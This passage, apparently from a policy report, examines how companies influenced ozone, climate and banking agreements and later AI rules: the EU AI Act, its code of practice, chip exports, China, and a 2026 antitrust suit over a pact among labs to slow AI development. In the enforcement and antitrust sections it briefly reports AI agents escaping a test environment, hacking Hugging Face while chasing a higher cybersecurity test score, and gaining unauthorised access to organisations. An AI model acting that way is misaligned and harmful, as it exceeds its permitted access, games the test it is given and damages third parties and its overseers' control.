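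At first the coalition got what it wanted. The 1992 UN climate convention contained no binding cuts, and the Clinton administration's 1993 plan relied on voluntary measures. The coalition began to lose in 1995, when governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate binding limits. The following year it joined an attack on Ben Santer, a lead author of the UN climate panel's latest report. One of the panel's officials called the attack "totally ineffective".

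The coalition had more success in the US Senate. Its head said it met members of Congress every week, and it worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel to gather support for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate passed the resolution 95–0 in July 1997. Five months later, negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to cut their emissions and exempted developing ones. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

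It is unclear how much the coalition contributed to this. Notes prepared for a June 2001 meeting between officials and the coalition include the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". That is unusually direct evidence, but the line may have been meant to flatter the coalition. The coalition's public relations firm claimed credit for the voluntary plan of 1993, but did so in material promoting its own services. Brulle thinks the coalition played an important part, but lists many other influences on American policy, including large companies acting alone, conservative think tanks and rival coalitions.

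The size of the Senate vote is a reason to doubt that lobbying made the difference. If all 95 senators who voted for the resolution would have opposed Kyoto, lobbying would need to have changed the minds of at least 62 of them, because 34 senators can block a treaty. Many represented states that depended on coal, oil, manufacturing or farming, and might have objected without being lobbied. However, the resolution was not binding, and Byrd later said he had meant it to strengthen American negotiators, so some senators may have been less opposed to a treaty than their votes suggest. The vote count also doesn't measure any effect that years of campaigning may already have had on what senators and their voters believed.

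Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, looked at the puzzle from the negotiators' side. Putnam's theory predicts that negotiators will avoid a deal that a legislature is bound to reject, yet these negotiators had seen the resolution months earlier. The researchers asked 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about three explanations:

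- Other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing.
- European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.
- The Clinton administration had given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that would make it look good.

The third explanation received the most support, though some interviewees strongly rejected it, and the second received the least. None of the three requires industry influence, but all of them assume the Senate's opposition, and the coalition had concentrated its efforts on the Senate. The interviews therefore don't establish how much the coalition mattered. At most, the evidence suggests that it helped to organise and harden an opposition that probably had enough votes already. In 1998 the coalition struggled to raise money for another campaign because most of its members believed the Senate would block the treaty anyway.

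Kyoto survived without the United States but covered much less of the world's emissions as a result. Other governments had accepted American ideas such as emissions trading, partly to persuade the United States to join, and these stayed in the treaty after it left. In Putnam's terms, the United States used its small win-set to obtain concessions but still did not ratify the treaty.

### Banking: arriving before everyone else

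A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks tend to want less of it than regulators do, because borrowed money is cheaper. The Basel Committee sets international minimums. When it wrote its first two accords, its members were central bankers and supervisors from a few rich countries. The first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital worth 8 per cent of their assets after weighting each asset for risk. A $100 million company loan had a weight of 100 per cent and needed $8 million of capital, while government bonds had a weight of zero and needed none.

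The committee began to revise these rules in 1998. It wanted the new accord, Basel II, to at least maintain the overall level of capital, treat banks more equally and cover more kinds of risk. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that Basel II achieved none of these aims because large international banks captured the process. He compares the committee's first proposals with the requests of the banks' lobby groups and with the final accord.

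| Subject | First proposal | Lobby groups' request | Final accord, 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of ordinary loans | Use ratings from outside agencies | Let large banks use their own models | Large banks may use their own models |
| Credit derivatives, which transfer the risk of a loan | An extra capital charge | No extra charge | No extra charge |
| Top-rated securities made from bundled loans | A weight of 20 per cent | Lower weights | A weight of 7 per cent for large banks |

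Because of the last change, a large bank with $100 million of these securities needed $0.56 million of capital for them instead of $1.6 million. Smaller banks that couldn't run their own models still needed $1.6 million. One official study estimated that minimum capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 per cent for banks using the most advanced method and rise by 1.7 per cent for those using the standard one.

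Lall thinks the large banks succeeded because they got involved first. A former chairman of the Basel Committee helped found their main lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, and the institute's head was a close friend of the chairman who oversaw most of the work on Basel II. The institute set up a group to advise on the new rules before negotiations began. In 1998 economists at the Bank of England had warned of "significant hurdles" to relying on banks' own models, but by mid-2000 every member of the committee had accepted the idea. Most small banks first learned of it from a draft published in 2001. By then regulators and large banks had invested so much in the new approach that it would have been very hard to abandon. When five large developing countries objected in 2002, the chairman accused them of trying to derail the process.

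One rival explanation is that powerful states got what they wanted. American regulators pushed for the 1988 accord to protect their banks from Japanese competition, and the political scientist Duncan Wood has argued that American power also explains Basel II. Lall answers that Basel II put America's own regional banks at a disadvantage and favoured large banks whatever their nationality. This is a good reply to the claim that governments were defending their whole banking industry, but a weaker one to the possibility that they cared most about their largest banks. Mitchell (2021) points out in *The Power of Delay* that states need a working financial system for their economies, so a government might go easy on big banks without any lobbying.

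Regulators may also have believed in the banks' models. The 1988 rules required the same capital for a loan to a secure company as for a customer's overdraft, which encouraged banks to choose the riskier of the two. An expert who wanted to fix this could have favoured more detailed models without prompting. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, cautions that scholars often attribute weak financial oversight to capture although they do not understand its precise mechanisms well.

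Lall does have evidence of how the industry influenced the rules on credit derivatives. A former committee member told him that the industry had convinced regulators that banks needed to hold less capital against these, which the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 proved false. But the banks may have believed it too, since many of them suffered badly in the crisis. If so, this would fit Wei and colleagues' definition of capture but not Carpenter and Moss's.

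Events after the crisis support Lall's point about access. The leaders of the G20 countries took charge of the reforms in public, and banks failed to talk them out of demanding stricter rules. In 2010 the details of the new accord, Basel III, went back to the Basel Committee, and the banks began to win concessions. Their lobby group predicted that a 2 per cent increase in capital requirements would reduce economic output by 3.1 per cent by 2015. The committee helped to produce a study that put the loss at only 0.38 per cent over five years. A month later, it still decided against a much larger increase and gave banks until 2019 to comply in full. The comparison between the two stages is imperfect because public anger was also fading as economies recovered. The banks did not win everything, since the minimum for the highest-quality capital rose from 2 to 4.5 per cent.

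In this case industry influence harmed the agreement's content, but it did not prevent an agreement and may even have made one easier to reach. Counting the countries that joined would not reveal this harm.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The three cases suggest four conditions that affect whether companies help or hinder an agreement. Frontier AI in 2026 meets some of them, though whether it meets a given condition often depends on the kind of rule.

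The first factor is whether companies have something else to sell. DuPont could replace CFCs with more expensive chemicals, while a coal company had no such option. A testing requirement doesn't create this problem for AI labs, because they can still sell a model once it passes. A limit on developing more capable models does create it, unless labs can find ways to make those models safe enough to release. Chemists in 1986 had a short list of molecules that would probably work as substitutes, but AI researchers have no comparable list of methods for controlling systems much more capable than today's. Dugoua's results are more encouraging. They suggest that companies look harder for a substitute once a binding agreement gives them a reason to, which supports starting with a modest limit and tightening it, as governments did with CFCs.

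How widely the cost is spread also matters. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so manufacturers could afford substitutes that cost several times more. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted that climate policy would be harder because its costs would fall on fewer industries. Labs could similarly spread the price of a safety test over millions of customers. But the cost of limiting the pace of development would fall mainly on a few labs, their investors and their chip suppliers, so such a limit is more like a limit on coal. A rule would also cost some labs more than others, and Maxwell and Briscoe think such differences make it possible for campaigners to ally with the companies that stand to gain.

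A credible threat of national rules helped to turn DuPont into a supporter of international ones. AI companies face such a threat only in part. The EU and three American states have frontier AI laws, and senators are negotiating a federal bill. If it passes, American labs could be bound by rules that don't apply to some foreign competitors, as DuPont was after the aerosol ban, and might lobby for an agreement that includes China. But for now federal testing is voluntary, and pre-emption could remove the state laws. Labs that expect to defeat or weaken national rules have less reason to want a treaty, as did the Global Climate Coalition's members after the United States settled for voluntary measures in 1993.

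The last condition, early access to closed negotiations, holds more for technical work on AI than for diplomacy. The UN's Global Dialogue is open to all states and produces no binding text, so companies gain little by influencing it early. Agreements on how to test models would be much more like Basel II, because few officials understand the details, labs have most of the information, and regulators could settle many questions without asking a legislature. Lall recommends keeping a clear distance between regulators and industry, and the tobacco treaty's rule on contact with companies has the same aim. But testing institutes currently need the labs' cooperation.

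Lall expects early access to matter little when legislators who understand an agreement must approve it, because they can still reject a deal that favours the companies that had that access. Kyoto shows the risk of requiring legislative approval. A treaty on frontier AI that needed the Senate's approval would be harder for labs to shape in private but easier for a minority of senators to block. Governments could avoid the Senate by leaving the agreement to regulators, but well-connected labs would then have more influence over its details. Legislatures almost everywhere approved the Montreal Protocol, but by then the largest CFC producer had already decided that it preferred a treaty to the rules it expected at home.

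## Industry influence on AI rules that cross borders

Governments have changed several AI rules since 2022 after companies asked them to. Campaigners have already obtained some of the companies' written requests, which can be compared with the rules that followed, though historians have not yet had decades to study these cases as they have with ozone and Kyoto.

Evidence of capture is strong only if a rule matches a company's request, nothing else explains the match equally well, and the rule clearly harmed the public. The evidence is partial if the explanation or the harm is in doubt, and weak if no one has documented a request, the rule did not follow the request, or another explanation fits better.

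### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the closest thing to international coordination on AI safety so far, because it binds 27 countries to the same rules. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. It classed hiring software as "high-risk" and set strict rules for it, but did not make clear how general-purpose models fit in.

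Companies wanted the rules to focus on how AI is used. In March 2023 Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Observatory is a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Microsoft's approach would have put most duties on the businesses that use a model rather than on the lab that builds it.

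In the same month, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the law proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had chosen lighter duties for what it called foundation models. Members had reported 67 meetings about AI in March alone. Two-thirds of the 277 meetings they reported in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, as were 84 of the 97 that senior Commission officials held. These counts measure only access, and companies may have asked for more meetings than anyone else. Some members needed no persuading, such as the conservative Axel Voss, who objected that the first plan would make many harmless activities high-risk.

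Parliament, the Commission and the member states then negotiated the final text in private. Readers can compare the companies' position papers from this stage with the resulting 2024 law.

| Request in 2023 | Company | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | No duty to have independent experts test a model |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Research and testing before release are exempt |
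| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Microsoft | Labs must document energy consumption |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft | Labs must publish a summary of training data |
| Reject a special tier for the most capable models | Google | The tier exists and has the strictest duties |

The companies got much of what they wanted on testing but lost on copyright and the top tier. They also disagreed. Microsoft wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, while Google opposed singling them out.

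The most serious threat to the rules came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributed this to intense lobbying by American companies. But France had hopes for its own start-up, Mistral, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. Industry may still have influenced Paris and Berlin, but the companies with the most influence may have been European. Cédric O, the former French minister who advised Mistral, helped to organise a letter against the rules from 150 European companies.

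The three governments did not get their way, and the Act contains binding duties for every large lab. The Observatory published both reports before negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, so its verdict that the companies had won was premature.

The evidence of capture is partial. The most likely case is the lack of a requirement to use independent testers. Microsoft asked in writing for this requirement to be left out, the US government suggested that testers need only be "sufficiently" independent, and the public lost a check on the labs' own results. However, several member states wanted lighter duties anyway, and no document shows that Microsoft's request decided the outcome.

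### The code of practice

The Act left the details to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Of the European cases, this code shows the closest match between what industry requested and what changed.

The second draft, from December 2024, listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that labs had to assess. Google and Microsoft each sent member states a confidential paper asking, in identical wording, for assessing this risk to become optional. The third draft, from March 2025, made it optional. The drafters also softened the copyright rules, replacing a duty to carry out "due diligence" on data from other companies with a duty to make reasonable efforts to get information about it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, describes these changes.

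The labs had better access than other participants. They attended workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while about 350 other organisations took part mainly in large online meetings. There they had to submit questions in advance, could not unmute themselves, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

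Companies saw the process differently. Google complained to the European Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, argued that the drafting had gone "off track early in the process". The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published. In its own account, it stressed that member states were closely involved and that the AI Office made sure all participants could contribute.

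The companies also had a legal argument, which is the best rival explanation for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most capable models, but much weaker systems can also discriminate. A careful lawyer might have moved discrimination to the optional list without hearing from Google. If the drafters kept notes on the third draft, those notes would help show whether they had this reason before they received the companies' papers.

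Companies had another advantage because the code was voluntary. The drafters had to make enough concessions to get the labs to sign, and one civil society participant said it would be "a joke" if they didn't. These concessions also result from industry influence. In July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing, but Meta refused despite the concessions.

This is also partial evidence of capture, though close to strong. The harm was mainly to protection against discrimination and to authors' rights. The final code still requires labs to assess whether models could escape human control or help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and generally to bring in outside evaluators. One person who worked on the code told the campaigners that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but much less than they resisted the copyright rules. After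 a complaint from a member of Parliament, the European Ombudswoman has since asked the Commission to explain possible gaps between the code and the Act (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

### Standards bodies

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on technical standards instead of a code. Companies that follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes the standards decides much of what the law requires in practice.

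A participant in this work told Corporate Europe Observatory that membership takes several hours a week and some money, which most campaign groups lack. The participant said large companies can gain influence by supplying the editor of a text and paying consultants who do not have to reveal their clients. "You pay to buy the votes", they said, and predicted that the AI standards would fall far short of the spirit of the Act.

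Wei and colleagues call this private regulator capture, and they describe how a company could sit on a standards committee and repeatedly stall the discussion. But the evidence from Europe is weak. It comes mostly from one anonymous person who spoke in 2023, before the committees had finished the standards, and did not identify a clause that a company had weakened. Standards committees also need engineers, most of whom work for companies.

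### The Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML asked for a delay, and a Commission spokesperson answered that there would be no pause or grace period (Digital Watch's *EU rejects delay for AI Act rollout*). In September the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, also spoke against a pause. In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026.

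Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the proposal with what companies had requested. The law firm Paul Weiss compares the proposal with the final law. Together, the two comparisons let readers follow three requests from the companies through the proposal to the final law.

| Subject | Industry request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
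| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of high-risk duties | At least 12 months after standards are available | Start date linked to standards | December 2027 for uses such as hiring, August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts |
| Registering systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | End the duty | End the duty | Keep a simpler version |
| Using sensitive data to detect bias | Allow it for all AI systems | Allow it more widely | Allow it more widely, if strictly necessary |

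Companies had more success with the Commission than with Parliament and the member states. Parliament and the member states kept the registration duty after the EU's data protection authorities objected to removing it, and they also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE had said in February 2026 that a delay was "not enough". Paul Weiss concluded that the final changes were more limited than some businesses may have hoped.

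The Good Lobby (2026) pointed out that seven of the eight changes in the campaigners' analysis closely matched the positions of large technology companies. The campaigners chose which changes to analyse, including changes to privacy law, and the figure does not show who persuaded the Commission. They thought insurers' lobbying had mattered most for the eighth change, which concerned automated decisions. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited them to answer the analysis.

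The official reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said this in November 2025 (Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025)), and *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from the standards body Danish Standards, gives the same explanation. This is a good reason because a company can hardly plan for a test that nobody has specified. Among member states, Poland had suggested a pause in June and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned concerns "from the industry and from our member states" when he explained why the Commission was considering changes.

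If companies had deliberately slowed the standards committees, the missing standards would themselves be a result of industry influence, but nobody has documented this. The Commission already knew the standards were late when it ruled out a pause in July. Between then and November, companies and the Trump administration put more pressure on it, and the standards remained unfinished, so the timing fits either pressure or late standards as the explanation.

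The delay is partial evidence of capture. The registration duty is evidence of influence on a proposal but not of capture, because the law kept the duty. Neither change had much effect on frontier safety. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and it allows the AI Office to charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

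### Enforcement since August 2026

A captured regulator would probably leave its new powers unused. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and by 1 September it had sent questions to more than 30 companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people and had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

That summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both labs voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission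 was preparing in December to open formal investigations of both labs, which could begin that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act's exemption for research could defeat both cases, because the models escaped during tests. Microsoft's request to exempt models that are not on the market looks more important in hindsight, but the exemption would probably exist without it, because the member states' draft of December 2022 had already exempted research and development, and universities wanted this too. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it might still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

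These steps are good evidence that companies don't control the Commission. They are weaker evidence that it would be equally strict with a European lab, since a fine on OpenAI would threaten few European jobs. But the Trump administration had threatened tariffs on governments that fine American technology companies, so enforcement carries a risk for the whole European economy. The Commission's independence is also in question over its appointment of an AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, which the Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into. Campaigners say he owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies (Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

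### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each country choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", so a country can join while requiring little of its AI companies.

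This outcome suits companies, and campaigners objected to it at the time. But there are no public papers from companies about it like those that Google and Microsoft sent about the AI Act. Negotiators drafted the text in a group that only states could join, which excluded both companies and campaigners.

The better explanation is that European governments wanted the United States to join. Most large labs are American, and American negotiators resisted binding duties for private companies. The United States had what Putnam calls a small win-set, meaning that few possible agreements could win approval at home, because any treaty with strict duties for companies would need the Senate's consent. Companies may have helped to make the win-set small, as the Global Climate Coalition tried to do before Kyoto, but that would be influence on American politics in general. The convention is therefore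 weak evidence of capture.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits moved away from safety between 2023 and 2026, possibly under the influence of the companies that attended them. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, Meta and Google criticised the EU's draft code. About a week after their criticism, Virkkunen promised in Paris that the code would not create "any extra burden".

That promise was a response to industry, but it concerned the code, not the summit's declaration. No known document shows a company asking the hosts to drop safety from the agenda. Summit coverage, such as the Reuters articles that Birhane and colleagues coded, cannot provide that evidence.

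The biggest change at the Paris summit was in the American position. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American administration had changed between Seoul and Paris, but the companies' interests had changed little. Vance also warned that large companies might want safety rules for their own benefit. The summits are therefore weak evidence of capture, unless one can show that the industry's money helped bring about the change of government.

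### Overriding American state laws

Several companies asked the federal government to override state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that labs cooperating voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state rules. Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned for a single national framework. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

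On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order with the same goal. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation, but a president cannot repeal state laws by order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

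The order matches what many companies wanted. David Sacks, who helped shape it, was a technology investor before he joined the White House. But he and Trump both favoured deregulation anyway, and the order presents state laws as an obstacle to American dominance in AI. The labs also did not all agree, since Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban.

The evidence of capture is weak for now, mainly because the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand. The evidence would be stronger if Congress replaced them with a less strict national law that followed a company's draft. Other countries would then find it harder to align their rules with American ones, since the states have written most of the existing binding rules.

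### Nvidia and chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to slow China's military and technological progress. The controls have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that they only helped Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, shortly after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The same month, Congress left out of its annual defence bill a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers first. Nvidia had lobbied against the proposal,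 while Microsoft and Anthropic supported it.

Other factors make it harder to attribute the H20 decision to lobbying. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a deal on rare earths. Sacks also believed that China would be less dangerous if it depended on American chips. The government's share of the revenue gave it a further motive.

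Nvidia's influence is better documented than that of most companies in the other American cases, because soon after its chief executive met the president, the policy changed in the way the chief executive wanted. The case is still only partial evidence of capture, because it is much less clear whether the public lost. If the sales help China build dangerous systems sooner, they also make the race harder to slow, but if Chinese leaders see the controls as an attempt to hold their country down, relaxing them could make talks easier.

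### Rivalry between states

Many people would attribute this record to governments' fear of a rival's military or economic power rather than to regulatory capture. In their view, governments would avoid strict AI rules even if no company lobbied them. This explanation fits the summits and the convention well. It also fits Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's speech in Paris, where she said she wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents".

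Rivalry between countries explains the details of the rules less well. Fear of falling behind the United States might lead the EU to loosen its rules, but it doesn't explain why assessing the risk of discrimination became optional in the draft that followed Google's and Microsoft's papers. Rivalry with China also doesn't explain selling it better chips. On this evidence, companies seem to influence what the rules contain more than whether governments agree to any. Banks similarly weakened the Basel II accord without preventing it.

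Companies also contribute to the fear of rivals. In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI called the Chinese lab DeepSeek "state-controlled" and presented relief from state laws as a way to stay ahead of China. Nvidia and Amodei both cite China, Nvidia to argue for selling chips there and Amodei to argue against it. The 150 European companies warned of a productivity gap with the United States. Companies use the fear of rivals to support such different requests that it gives officials no basis for choosing among them, but it does make any burden on a domestic company sound like a danger to the country.

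Governments use companies for their own purposes too. France treated Mistral as a national project. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the companies have used the American government to fight European rules. The evidence is equally consistent with the American government defending its companies because it wants American technology to dominate.

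A safety rule that suits a government's strategy but not its companies could help distinguish between these explanations. Mandatory security against theft of model weights would be such a rule, since it protects a country's lead but is expensive for labs. If Washington kept such security voluntary after labs objected to the cost, rivalry would be a poor explanation. An agreement with China to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions would be a poor test, because it costs labs almost nothing.

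### Does capture make sense in China?

Regulatory capture involves companies influencing the government, but in China much of the influence goes the other way. Companies must register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and the state can punish a firm that resists. In 2025, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington allowed its sale, although many wanted the chip. If Beijing keeps rules light because it wants strong national labs, that is industrial policy rather than capture.

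Companies still have some influence in China. The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. After companies and academics commented, the final version that July asked companies to take effective measures to improve truth and accuracy, and exempted systems not offered to the public. These changes resemble the ones companies won in Europe. But the Chinese economy was weak that year and other ministries wanted growth, so the government may have needed little persuading. China has no public register of lobbying like the EU's, which makes the counterfactual test very hard to apply. The case is weak evidence of capture, though if stronger evidence existed, the lack of records would hide it.

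Recent official statements suggest that Beijing is growing more concerned about AI safety. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

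An essay does not bind the government, and a state can use safety language to make a rival look reckless. A law limiting what Alibaba or DeepSeek may release would be more convincing, especially if it took effect before any agreement with the United States. It would also show whether a state that can overrule its companies is willing to do so when that would slow its national industry.

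## Companies asking to slow down together: the 2026 antitrust dispute

In most of the European and American cases, companies asked governments for fewer limits. In September 2026, the leaders of four AI companies instead backed limits on how fast they improve their own models. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the US government for an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Six days later, customers sued all four companies, accusing them of making such an agreement without permission.

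Rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly may be protecting the public from a disaster, acting as a cartel, or both. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves.

### From a petition to a lawsuit

People were already discussing a slowdown in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later told a podcast that labs might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

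More than 1,100 people signed a statement on pacing that month, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, according to The AI Daily Brief. They argued that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace.

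*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted the exemption by mid-September. The senators' effort came before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have prompted it, but companies may have asked senators for the exemption in private.

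In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm this, not halting training. Labs can admit evaluators, the first step of his plan, without an agreement between them, but they need one to set common limits, the second step. He thought the government should mediate the labs' talks or at least allow them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

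Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed in July. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

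### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are restricting output and quality, much as oil producers might agree to pump less oil.

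Most cartels are secret, but the plaintiffs say this one was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs cite only executives' public statements and press reports. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

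These statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than they first appear. Altman's "I agree with Dario" could mean that he shares an opinion or that he accepts an offer. He committed OpenAI only to admitting evaluators, which doesn't limit how fast it can develop models. His remark about not waiting for an exemption referred to beginning "the work of providing this confidence", which sounds more like verification than a limit on the speed of development. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to state facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors can behave alike without one.

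Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies were talking privately. The talks were probably lawful if the companies compared ways to stop agents escaping from tests, but the plaintiffs have a much better case if the companies discussed when each would release its next model.

The alleged harm is also unusual because it doesn't involve a price increase. The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay for steady improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is an overcharge. Suppose the slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less than it would have been. Each subscriber could claim $2 a month, which the law would triple to $6. For 10 million subscribers over six months, the companies would owe $360 million.

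To prove a loss like this, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. They concede that no effect on products had appeared when they sued, but argue that the companies' incentives to invest and release models had already changed. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which makes a slowdown harder to see but doesn't rule one out, since progress might have been faster still without the agreement.

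By 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. No judge had yet ruled on the allegations or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

### What competition law allows

Lawyers call a bare agreement between competitors to limit output a naked restraint, and American courts usually condemn it without examining its effects. When competitors cooperate on something that could benefit customers, such as a technical standard, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harms and benefits to competition.

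Safety is hard to fit into this comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Labs could more easily defend an agreement to test whether agents delete users' files, because customers would get a better product. An agreement to delay a model that might help someone build a biological weapon mainly protects people who aren't customers, so the labs' defense would be more like the engineers', although the agreement could benefit the public much more.

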